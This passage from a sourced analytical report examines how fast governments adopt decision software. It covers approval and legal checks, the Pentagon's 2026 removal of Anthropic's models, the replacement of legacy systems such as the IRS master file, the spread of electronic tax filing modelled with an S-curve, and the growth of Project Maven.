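| Paperwork Reduction Act | Delays new forms and surveys of the public | Mainly three to five |
| US high-impact duties | Delay use, and forbid it while an agency fails them without a waiver | Four and five |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Forbids use unless an exception applies | Five, and probably some of four |
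| German Administrative Procedure Act | Forbids full automation where officials have discretion, and elsewhere requires a law | Five |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Will delay use from December 2027 | Three to five |

The United States has no general federal ban like the one in the GDPR. Constitutional rights to notice and a hearing still limit how an agency can use automated refusals, but people usually have to enforce those rights in court after a refusal.

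### Arguments over the checks

Critics say that governments designed many of these checks for software that stays the same for years. According to Brookings, respondents to a White House request for comments named FedRAMP, authorizations to operate and the Federal Acquisition Regulation among the rules that had been slow to adapt to AI. Brookings adds the Paperwork Reduction Act. FedRAMP accepted part of this criticism in 2025, saying that its requirements had pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, which were worse and cost more than the commercial ones. A US official who uses GenAI.mil said in September 2026 that 20 minutes with a commercial chatbot at home matched four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with FedRAMP's account.

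Defenders reply that a wrong decision about someone's income or liberty does more harm than a late one. An administrator can trace an ordinary database query, but nobody may be able to reconstruct why a language model suggested refusing a claim. A claimant who doesn't know the reason for a refusal can hardly contest it. Defenders also point to Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI interfered too far with privacy and left the system too opaque to check. SyRI only suggested whom to investigate, so the objection also applies to software that doesn't make decisions alone.

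Some people think the security checks are too weak. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product although its reviewers could not vouch for its security. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between its servers. A supplier can spend years under review without the agency learning whether the product is safe.

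The two sides are largely arguing about different rules. The delays that critics can measure come from security approval and the Paperwork Reduction Act, while defenders worry about unlawful decisions, which impact assessments, appeal rights and limits on automation are meant to address. A government could speed up the first two processes without changing these safeguards, and FedRAMP has started to do so for security approval. It is unknown whether its faster reviews miss more weaknesses. The critics' strongest evidence is that FedRAMP cut its final review from more than a year to a month largely by reassigning staff, which suggests that much of the wait added no protection.

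### Losing approval

A government can also withdraw permission after staff have come to depend on a product. Some withdrawals are routine, such as when a cloud company stops answering FedRAMP's messages and loses its certification. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 affected far more systems.

The US military used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, partly through Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. A memo in March extended the order to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Units could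 apply for an exemption only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains part of the delay. The Pentagon's second removal memo is dated 2 April. The Air Force took 49 days to issue its own order, which was less than a page long, and its research laboratory took another 49 days to send contractors a formal notice. Contractors then had to find out whether they used Claude at all, because one supplier's program may use another's model without the customer knowing.

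Replacing the model may have been the easier part. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had reason to present the change as a success, and his figure may not include contractors' own systems. Still, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, about seven months after the removal began, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

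Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September, four days before the removal deadline, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Even if Anthropic had won both cases, most of the work would already have gone to its competitors.

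Michael said that, regardless of who was right in the dispute, the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. Keeping several approved models ready makes it easier to drop one, but each must pass its own security review and stay approved as it changes.

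## How long does it take to replace the old systems that hold the rules?

A US agency can replace a handful of old programs in about four years, but the largest systems take far longer. In 2009, the IRS began its current attempt to replace the system that holds individual tax accounts, and it still has not finished. Engineers can sometimes connect new software to the old system instead of waiting for a replacement.

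### Why core decisions run on old code

Governments tended to computerise their largest and most repetitive decisions first. The IRS's Individual Master File, which holds each taxpayer's account, has run since 1962, according to a history in FCW (2016). Programmers have added new tax laws to it ever since. The code now records how the agency applies those laws, probably including exceptions that few current staff have ever had to think about.

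Suppose an unemployment office wants AI to settle claims like the warehouse worker's. The software has to read her wages, her earlier claims and any debt from a past overpayment, all of which may sit in a system from the 1970s. Paying her also means entering the award in the exact form the system accepts. At level three an official can do this, so the software only needs to read the records. At level five the software must change them itself, and a mistake could stop payments to other people too.

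Other programs also depend on the old system. Nearly all IRS systems rely, directly or indirectly, on output from the master file, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). So engineers who change the format of a field have to find every program that reads it.

The old programming languages are another obstacle. Much of the master file is written in assembly language, which spells out a computer's individual steps and may run only on one type of machine. Many other federal systems use COBOL, a business language from 1959. Walsh (2023) told Congress in a GAO testimony, *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, that the Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL programs. The few people who understand such code have to keep it running, update it for each year's changes in the law and explain it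 to the team building its replacement.

### The ten systems GAO named

In June 2019 GAO picked the ten federal systems most in need of replacement. It started with 65 that agencies considered critical and scored each on its age, the age of its hardware, its importance and its security risk. The ten were about 8 to 51 years old and cost about $337 million a year to run. That total includes some other Social Security machines whose costs the agency could not separate. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons.

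| Agency | What the system does | Age in 2019, years | Oldest hardware, years | Complete plan in June 2019? | Complete plan by May 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Holds taxpayer information | 51 | 4 | Partial | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | Supports clinical work and patient administration | 50 | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Education | Holds student information | 46 | 3 | No | Yes |
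| Social Security | Holds information on beneficiaries | 45 | 5 | Partial | Yes |
| Transportation | Holds information on aircraft | 35 | 7 | No | No |
| Personnel Management | Supports the agency's other IT | 34 | 14 | Partial | No |
| Interior | Supports dams and power plants | 18 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Small Business | Controls access to applications | 17 | 10 | Partial | Yes |
| Defense | Manages maintenance for wartime readiness | 14 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
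| Homeland Security | Carries network traffic | 8 to 11 | 11 | Partial | Yes |

The systems for taxpayers, students and Social Security beneficiaries probably matter most for core decisions. All three were at least 45 years old but ran on hardware no more than five years old. The agencies had kept moving the old programs onto new machines, so hardware was not holding the agencies back.

Treasury's system may be the master file. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* infers this from GAO's description, which mentions assembly language and the many IRS processes that depend on the system. The stated age doesn't quite fit, since the master file dates from 1962 and would have been 57 in 2019.

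By May 2023, eight of the ten agencies had a complete plan, meaning one that sets out milestones, the work required and what will happen to the old system. Two had one in 2019. An agency can have a plan for years without replacing anything, so these figures are a weak measure of progress. The Department of Transportation had expected its new system to go live in autumn 2022, but by May 2023 it had still not given GAO a documented plan.

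GAO's January 2025 high-risk update, *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges*, describes a similar problem across the whole government. In 2016, GAO recommended that OMB finish its guidance on how agencies should identify and rank their old systems. OMB said in March 2024 that it had met the intent of the recommendation, but GAO disagreed and still counted it as open that December.

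Agencies have a financial reason to wait. By September 2024, the IRS had spent $2 billion on replacing the master file, enough to run all ten systems for about six years. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that replacing some of its systems could cost more than maintaining them. But waiting also has risks. In June 2015, a hardware failure in the State Department's ageing consular systems halted visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas.

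### Three ways to replace a system

The simplest method to describe is a complete rewrite, in which the agency builds a new system and moves everyone to it at once. The agency never has to keep two live systems in agreement. But nobody knows how well the new system handles real cases until it is handling all of them, and an error can affect everyone on the same day. Legislators also keep changing the rules while engineers are building the system.

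Replacing a system in parts limits the damage from any one error, but the old and new systems then have to work side by side. The IRS planned in 1997 to keep two sets of taxpayer records synchronised, but later chose to move accounts gradually into a new database, deleting each from the master file as it went (Daukantas, *IRS to upgrade file system gradually*, 2000). The new database processed 40 million returns in 2009 and produced refunds one to eight days faster, but it made the agency's systems more complex (Route Fifty, *Stuck in the mud*, 2010). The IRS halted development of the database because of "unexpected complexities" (Route Fifty, *GAO*, 2009). The agency had started with the simplest returns, as most agencies would, and left the hardest accounts until last, so early progress on such a project is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

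An agency can also keep the old system and add a layer of programs that pass data between it and newer software. The IRS completed two parts of such a layer in January 2026, according to its *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. One lets newer applications look up taxpayers' accounts in a modern database. The other creates transactions that update the master file and records whether each one went through. An AI system could in principle use similar connections to read an account and post a decision.

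A cheaper version, robotic process automation, has software fill in the old system's screens as a clerk would. It needs no change to the old code, but it can break when someone redesigns a screen.

Both kinds of layer keep the old system's limitations. The master file can't give staff a real-time view of an account, so a program that relies on it may decide a case using yesterday's balance. The agency also has to maintain both the layer and the old code, and it still needs people who understand them.

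### The master file, Universal Credit and Phoenix

| Project | Plan | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US master file, first attempt | Ready by late 2001 for $66 million | IRS stopped work in 2009 | About $400 million |
| US master file, second attempt | Second of three phases complete by January 2014 | Unfinished; main processing engine live since mid-2025 | $2 billion by September 2024 |
| Britain's Universal Credit | All claimants moved by October 2017 | Open to new claims nationwide in December 2018; deadline for moving the rest later set at March 2026 | £1.9 billion by mid-2018, including running costs |
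| Canada's Phoenix payroll | Launch in 2015, within a C$310 million programme | Launched in 2016 with serious errors | More than C$3 billion |

The IRS's first attempt to replace its master file ran eight years past its deadline and cost about six times the original estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Business Systems Modernization Program* (2024). The second attempt began in 2009. Its first phase finished two years late, in January 2014, the same month the second phase was due. GAO's *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021) found that the IRS had revised the programme's goals seven times between 2016 and 2019. The IRS pushed the second phase's deadline back from 2014 to 2023 and narrowed its aim from replacing the whole master file to replacing the file's core functions.

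Many of the interruptions came mostly from changes in staffing, funding and priorities, not from programming. During the pandemic the IRS moved staff to more urgent work, which delayed key development by seven months. In 2022 it suspended the project and shifted $400 million of modernisation money to a backlog of paper returns and letters. After Congress provided more money, the agency aimed to finish in fiscal 2028. In March 2025 it paused all its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities, although some work on the master file continued.

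The most important result so far is a new processing engine. In April 2016 the IRS began a project to convert two of the master file's most complex programs, which post transactions and settle accounts, from assembly language to Java. It planned to switch over in January 2025 but decided to wait until after that year's filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million (Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024)). The engine has been in use since mid-2025, nine years after the project began. The IRS still has to convert other parts of the master file and plans to work on them through fiscal 2027.

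Universal Credit merged six British benefits and tax credits into one monthly payment. The government planned to launch it nationally in October 2013 and move every claimant onto it within four years. By early 2013 the project was in such trouble that ministers ordered a reset, and the department later wrote off tens of millions of pounds of software. It kept the first version running in some jobcentres while its own staff built a new one. The new version reached every jobcentre in December 2018, but many people on the older benefits still had to move. The deadline for moving them was March 2026, more than eight years later than originally planned.

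Software caused only part of that delay. The government was also changing the benefits themselves and the work of jobcentres, councils and the tax authority. Ministers altered the policy and slowed the rollout as evidence of hardship emerged. Replacing the same computers without changing anyone's entitlement would probably have taken less time.

Phoenix determines how much Canada's federal civil servants are paid, though the government acts here as an employer. Officials launched it in February and April 2016 to replace a 40-year-old system. It had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules. To stay within the budget, managers removed or postponed more than 100 functions and cancelled a pilot that would have tested the system in one department. They had also laid off many of the pay advisers who knew how to correct mistakes. Tens of thousands of people then received too much, too little or nothing.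 Canada's auditor general called the project an "incomprehensible failure" in 2018. Phoenix launched only months late, so it would count among the quicker replacements if delay were measured by launch date.

### Why famous cases mislead

All three projects are useful for studying delay because their original plans are public and auditors followed them for years. But audits tend to cover projects in trouble, and all three were unusually large, so their average overstates how long a typical replacement takes.

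A project at the US housing department went much better. The department used $13.9 million from the Technology Modernization Fund to modernise a mainframe and five COBOL applications. The work ran from August 2018 to August 2022 with no reported overrun, and the department expected to save about $8 million a year. The project was small and its figures come from the government's own website, but there may be many similar projects that no auditor has written about.

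State unemployment systems are closer to the subject because they hold the records and rules for core decisions. Ohio modernised the tax part of its system between 2018 and 2021, and Pennsylvania modernised the benefits and appeals parts of its system between 2015 and 2021. Both were among eight states that GAO examined. Six of the eight still had unfinished work in February 2023, including Ohio, which was still planning its benefits and appeals part. Three to six years is therefore a reasonable range for completed projects of this kind, but it is too low for all projects because it omits the unfinished ones.

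Official on-time figures understate how long replacement takes, whereas famous failures overstate it. The IRS reported that it delivered 181 of 190 modernisation projects on time in fiscal 2024, counting anything up to 15 days late as on time. These projects were small parts of larger programmes, and the agency measured them against its latest schedule. GAO found that the IRS's quarterly reports to Congress omitted earlier goals, so they did not show the nine-year slip in the master file programme.

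### Does AI shorten the work?

Language models can translate old code much faster than people can, and they can explain what an unfamiliar program does. The explanations may matter more to an agency whose experts are about to retire. But faster translation shortens a replacement only to the extent that translation was causing the delay, and the agency also has to test the new code, move the data and agree on the rules.

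According to its capital plan, the IRS converted several of the master file's early processing steps to Java in fiscal 2025, then used AI-assisted tools to improve the new code's performance. The agency did not credit AI with the conversion itself or report any time saved. It planned to convert more of these steps in fiscal 2026 and 2027. AI has therefore helped with part of the master file, but this is weak evidence that it has shortened the replacement of a whole system.

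The new processing engine gives a better idea of how much time AI might save. Its results had to match those of the old programs before it could replace them, so the IRS ran large amounts of tax data through both and investigated every difference. The agency wanted 38 processing cycles without a defect before it began running the two side by side in April 2024, but by September 2023 the team knew it would miss this target. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the IRS started the parallel run anyway and kept fixing defects during it. The IRS commissioner said the agency would not turn off the old system right away even after switching to the new one (Nextgov's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024)).

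The team began charting its progress on defects in October 2022, more than two and a half years before the engine went live. If an AI had produced the same Java code on the first day, in April 2016, and testing and repairs had taken just as long, the engine could have gone live around the end of 2018, cutting a nine-year project to less than three years. This probably overstates what faster translation alone would save, because planning, staff shortages and interruptions took up some of the earlier years. But an AI that made fewer mistakes or fixed them faster would also shorten testing.

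Some kinds of testing are hard to speed up. In October 2023 the engine took 4.6 hours to do work it had to finish in three, and engineers solved this by giving it more of the mainframe's capacity. Tests also competed with live tax processing for that capacity. The IRS can replay old returns at any time, but it can watch a real filing season only once a year. It was reluctant to change engines during a filing season, so missing the January date by a few weeks could mean waiting until summer.

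Moving the data involves different problems. Tests of the engine revealed inconsistencies in the master file's records that caused no trouble in the old system but kept the new results from matching the old ones. An AI could find many of these and suggest corrections, but someone still has to decide whether an odd entry from decades ago is an error or the correct result of a law that has since expired. The paper file that would settle the question may no longer exist.

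People also have to agree on what the new system should do. When the old and new results differ, the old program may be wrong. Suppose a pension program has been rounding one group's payments down for 30 years, contrary to the law. An exact translation would preserve the mistake, but correcting it might mean the government owes money to thousands of people. An AI can find the discrepancy and estimate the bill, but ministers, lawyers or a court would probably have to decide whether to pay it. The IRS faced a milder version of this problem, and left what it called "acceptable differences" alone after checking that they would not harm other systems.

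AI could plausibly take several years off the replacement of a system whose rules are staying the same, since people can check most of the work by comparing the new system's results with the old one's. It would save a smaller share of the time on a project like Universal Credit, in which the government was still deciding whom to pay and how much. It would not have prevented the IRS's pauses in 2022 and 2025, when managers moved money or reconsidered their priorities. AI may shorten the wait most by making it cheaper to build the layers that connect new software to the old system, since an agency could then start using the new software years before it retires the old system.

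## How fast did online government services spread?

The share of individual tax returns filed electronically took more than 20 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the United States, and at most ten years in Estonia. The IRS added electronic filing to its old system in 1986 and did not have to replace its master file first. Returns filed online today still end up in that file.

### Launch, availability and use

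The spread of an online service can refer to any of three curves. A launch curve shows how many countries have the service at all. An availability curve shows how many agencies, places or kinds of case it covers. A use curve shows how much of the public's business goes through it.

In the United States, electronic tax filing launched many years before most taxpayers used it. According to the agency's official history (IRS, 2011), five tax preparers in three metropolitan areas sent in 25,000 returns in a 1986 pilot, and an IRS employee had to plug the telephone into a modem by hand for each transmission. A launch curve counts the United States from 1986. The IRS extended the service to 36 states in 1989 and nationwide in 1990, and by 1994 it could accept about 98% of individual returns electronically. In 1995, however, only 10% of returns arrived that way, according to an IRS table reproduced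 in *How Electronic Tax Returns Have Become the US Standard* (PK, 2015).

Availability also varies within countries. The European Commission's *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that levels of government in the EU still differ in the services they offer online. A town hall may still require paper forms years after the national tax office has stopped printing them.

### A formula for the pace

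The S-shaped adoption curve has a simple formula if everyone eventually adopts:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the share of returns filed electronically in year t, t₀ is the year when that share reaches half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The share reaches 10% when exp(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9, (ln 9)/k years before t₀, and 90% when that term equals 1/9, (ln 9)/k years after t₀. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes (2 ln 9)/k years, or about 4.39/k. That is about 22 years if k is 0.2 and just under nine if k is 0.5.

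Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t₀). This is a straight line with slope k, so a few yearly shares are enough to estimate k by fitting a line to their values of ln(p/(1 − p)). Comparing k across periods shows whether adoption sped up. Yearly gains in percentage points are a poor measure of that, because the curve is steepest in the middle even when k is constant. With k at 0.2, the share rises by about five points a year near t₀ but by less than two points a year near 10% or 90%.

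### Electronic tax filing in the United States

Fitting the line to the 20 yearly shares in the IRS table for returns filed from 1995 to 2014 gives a k of 0.20 and a t₀ of early 2005. The curve takes about 22 years to go from 10% to 90% and stays within about three percentage points of the actual share in all 20 years.

| Year of filing | Actual share | Curve rising to 100% | Curve rising to 95% |
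|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.02% | 2% | 2% |
| 1990 | About 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1995 | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 2000 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| 2005 | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| 2010 | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| 2012 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 2015 | 86% (projected) | 88% | 86% |
| 2025 | 94% | 98% | 94% |

The 2015 figure is a projection reported by the Journal of Accountancy. The 2025 figure is for the fiscal year and comes from the IRS's *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued*. The fit excludes years before 1995 because IRS figures for some of those years include paper returns printed by computer.

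The curve is too high at both ends. In 1986 it is about a hundred times too high, because the pilot covered only three metropolitan areas and only five preparers agreed to join. Returns then grew 168-fold in four years as the agency opened the service to more of the country, far faster than the later curve would suggest. In 2025 the curve is too high because some people still file on paper. A curve that levels off at 95%, a limit chosen with hindsight, fits better. It has a k of 0.22 and reaches 90% in about 2017, 23 years after reaching 10%.

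A June press release from the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) gives an even higher figure, 98%, but that covers only returns the IRS had processed by the end of the spring filing season. People who file late use paper more often. In its *Annual Report to Congress* (2012), ETAAC, the committee that advises the IRS on electronic filing, expected the full-year share to be about three points below the April share.

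In 1998, when about 20% of individual returns were filed electronically, Congress set the IRS a goal of 80% by 2007. Meeting it would have required a k of 0.31, but k had been only 0.26 over the previous three years. The IRS reached 57.6% in 2007, according to the IRS Oversight Board's *Electronic Filing 2008* (2009). It passed 80% five years late, in 2012, when ETAAC's *Annual Report to Congress* (2013) put the share at 80.4%.

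That result covered only individual returns. The IRS had meanwhile adopted a new goal of 80% by 2012 for all major returns combined, including business returns, but it missed that too, reaching 71%. Only 28% of employment tax returns, which employers file about their payrolls, were electronic that year. The Oversight Board thought refunds explained much of the gap. Electronic filing brings a refund sooner, and about 80% of individual returns lead to one, compared with fewer than 10% of business and charity returns. In its *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), ETAAC still asks the IRS to prioritize electronic filing of employment returns.

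The remaining paper returns made up 6% of individual returns in the 2025 filing season but 72% of the cost of processing individual returns, according to *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing*. An agency that has moved 94% of its cases to a new system may therefore have saved much less than 94% of the work.

### Estonia, Australia and Brazil

Estonia opened online tax filing in 2000, and more than 90% of returns came in online by about 2010. That implies a k of at least 0.44, more than twice the American figure. Estonians could log in with the same codes they used for online banking, and later with a state identity card. Many people only had to check and confirm their return, because the tax office filled in much of it with data from employers. Estonia also has simple income tax rules and only about 1.3 million people. Part of its advantage came from starting ten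 years after the United States had gone nationwide, when many more homes and offices were online.

MITRE's *Advancing E-file Study Phase 1 Report* (2008), a study for the IRS, put the share of individual tax returns filed electronically in 2006 at 80% in Australia and about 55% in both Canada and the United States. Most of the Australian returns came through a system for tax agents, so a few thousand firms could move millions of taxpayers to electronic filing.

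Brazil, a large developing country, also moved quickly. It already accepted individual tax returns on diskette when it began taking them over the internet in 1997, and it abolished the paper form in 2011, so the electronic share reached 100% within 14 years of the internet launch. But only about one Brazilian in eight filed a return at the time, because people on low incomes did not have to. Filers were richer than average and more likely to own a computer, so their adoption rate is weak evidence of how fast a service for poor families would spread there.

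### What the UN index measures

The United Nations has compared countries' online services since 2001. Its newest E-Government Survey, released on 19 November 2026, covers 194 countries. South Korea is first, followed by Denmark and Singapore. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675, and that 151 countries are now in the two highest of four groups, up from 138. All regions improved, but about 87% of Africans live in countries that score below the world average. The survey also scores the online services of one city in each country, and 68 cities reached the top group, up from 42 in 2024.

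The score is the average of three indices, for online services, telecommunications and human capital, which includes literacy and schooling, according to the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024). A country that scores 0.7 on online services, 0.7 on telecommunications and 0.8 on human capital would have an overall score of 0.73. If phone companies improved their networks enough to raise telecommunications to 0.85, the overall score would rise to 0.78, although no government office had changed anything. An increase of 0.09 in one index would produce the whole worldwide gain since 2024. The UN also revises its method with each edition, so some changes in score may reflect those revisions.

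The index is closest to an availability curve, but it also includes measures of how well equipped the public is to use online services. It does not measure how many people use them. Pakistan rose 17 places to 119th in 2026, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan climbs 17 places to rank 119th in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026), but its rank could have risen with little change in how Pakistanis deal with their government.

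The online services score also doesn't measure what happens after someone submits an application. A country can score highly for an online visa form even if an official prints each application and decides it by hand. An old mainframe that calculates pensions from paper claims makes decisions but adds nothing to the score. The 2026 survey says that officials must remain responsible for decisions.

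The OECD publishes its own index of governments' efforts to lay the foundations for digital services, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025*. South Korea also leads this index, but Denmark is eighth. Neither index gives the share of decisions at any of the five levels of adoption.

### What speeds adoption

The best evidence on what speeds adoption is for mandates. Until 2009, federal law barred the IRS from requiring electronic filing of individual returns. Paid preparers used software for nearly all their work but often printed the returns, and in 2007 their clients mailed in more than 23 million of these printed returns, according to Accounting Today's *ETAAC, IRS Oversight Board weigh in on e-file progress* (2008). In November 2009 Congress required most preparers to file electronically. The IRS applied the rule in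 2011 to preparers with at least 100 returns and in 2012 to those with at least 11.

The electronic share rose by three percentage points in 2010, eight in 2011 and four in 2012. The corresponding values of k were 0.15, 0.42 and 0.23. At the 2010 pace, the share would have passed 80% in about 2014, so the mandate probably saved about two years. Other changes may have helped, such as two large software companies ending their charges for electronic filing in 2008, but their timing fits the jump less well. The mandate was also unusually easy to comply with, because the preparers already had the software and the completed returns.

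A target without a mandate seems to have had less effect. The chairman of the Oversight Board said it was doubtful that the IRS would have made such progress without Congress's 80% goal, Nextgov reported in 2008. But k fell from 0.26 in the three years before Congress set the goal to 0.21 in the seven years after, though it might have fallen further without the goal.

American states could have provided a better test. By May 2008 at least 18 of them required some tax preparers to file state returns electronically. The IRS Oversight Board wrote in its *Annual Report to Congress* (2005) that such mandates might also be raising federal electronic filing, but that proving it would take further study. Preparers in the states that imposed mandates may already have been more willing to file electronically.

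Shared identity systems may help online services spread, but this is hard to prove. One login for every agency saves people from registering again and lets an office confirm who is applying. Denmark has had a national login since 2010, and in 2014 it made digital letters from the government compulsory for residents aged 15 and over, with exemptions. It led the UN ranking from 2018 to 2024, but its ranking doesn't show how much was due to the login and how much to the compulsion. In the United States, taxpayers have been able to sign with a personal number since 2002 instead of mailing a signed form. The number works only for taxes, but it removed a similar nuisance, yet k was about 0.21 in both the three years before and the three years after. The IRS had been testing paperless signatures since 1999, so the benefit may have come gradually.

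Researchers also study whether governments copy each other. In 1990 the political scientists Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry found that American states were more likely to start a lottery if their neighbours had one. Others have since applied similar methods to online services, with mixed results. Neighbours often have similar incomes, voters and suppliers, so they may adopt the same service at about the same time without copying each other.

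Richer countries generally offer more government services online. In 2024, the least developed countries' average online services score was 43% below the world average (United Nations, 2024). Studies that compare national income with the full UN index are partly circular, because the index also includes telecommunications and schooling, which cost money. Income also doesn't fully determine a country's rating, since Kazakhstan and Poland entered the UN survey's top class in 2026, the same year the much richer United States returned to it.

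### What the curves can say about decision software

Electronic filing changed how returns reach the IRS, which was already using a computerized master file to process taxpayers' accounts. The 22 years therefore measure how long the public took to switch from paper, not how long officials took to trust a program with a decision.

Millions of taxpayers and preparers decided separately whether to file electronically, which tends to produce a smooth adoption curve. A benefits agency, by contrast, can move every claim to new software at once, or a court can stop it from using the software at all. Adoption of decision software within one agency may therefore look more like a step than an S-curve. Neither the American k of 0.20 nor the Estonian k of 0.44 can be applied directly to decision software.

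The curves are more useful for checking claims about access. In 1994 nearly every American taxpayer could have filed electronically, but about nine in ten did not, even though the service worked and brought refunds sooner. A count of agencies that own an AI product likewise measures availability, and use may follow many years later.

A model that fits past data well can still forecast badly. In 2008 MITRE had more than 20 years of experience with electronic filing to draw on, and its report showed a projection in which the share of returns filed electronically stayed below 80% even in 2014. The IRS passed 80% in 2012, after Congress changed the law. In 2005 the Oversight Board had used a straight line to predict 79.6% for 2011, less than two points above the 77.8% that ETAAC later reported. Anyone forecasting the spread of decision software would also have to guess future laws, including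 laws that forbid its use.

Online services make later automation easier, because a program can immediately check a claim that arrives as data. This advantage matters less now that language models can read scanned forms and handwritten letters. A government that still receives most claims on paper could use software to assess them without first persuading the public to go online.

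## How long did earlier decision software take to become routine?

Governments relied on other kinds of software for core decisions well before they had language models. In four of five well-documented cases, the software became routine between a few months and about eight years after its first use. In the fifth, judges kept departing from the software's advice. The two quickest cases both involved recovering benefit payments and ended in scandal.

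### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. In a statement to Congress, the head of the Pentagon's AI office wrote that analysts typically spent 16 hours a day looking for small signs of danger (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The first programs, which marked vehicles and people in the video, reached units in the Middle East that December. They helped analysts decide where to look, a decision made several steps before choosing a target.

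Google supplied some of the early technology. Thousands of its employees objected to military work, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew its contract. Palantir, which makes software for combining data from many sources, stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main supplier since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

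Stanley told Congress that good image recognition was not enough while analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens and a set of PowerPoint slides. Maven's engineers went to work alongside military units and built a single program around the way those units made decisions. This program, the Maven Smart System, is what most people now mean by Maven. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a strike goes through five steps:

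1. The program puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target.
3. An analyst accepts or rejects the label.
4. The program ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit the target, taking into account time, distance and fuel.
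5. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

In February 2024 a Central Command official confirmed that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The confirmation came a little over six years after the software first reached the field, though some units may have used it this way earlier. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting team matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Maven probably wasn't the only cause, because weapons and communications also improved over those 20 years.

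In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to bring the Maven AI tools to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026, every combatant command was using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

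| Date | Reported users |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 5,000 |
| May 2025 | About 20,000 |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 |
| 22 September 2026 | More than 100,000 |

The first figure is an inference from Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, in which the head of the agency then managing Maven said that use had quadrupled in a year to about 20,000 people. The last two come from a Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The official linked the latest rise to the war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

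Early in an S-curve, the number of users grows almost exponentially, at a rate close to k. If Maven eventually has far more than 100,000 users, its growth since spring 2024 implies a k of about 1.25, six times the 0.20 for American electronic tax filing. But electronic filing grew just as fast in its first four years, at a rate of 1.28, and slowed sharply once it was available nationwide. Maven's growth may also slow once every unit that wants accounts has them.

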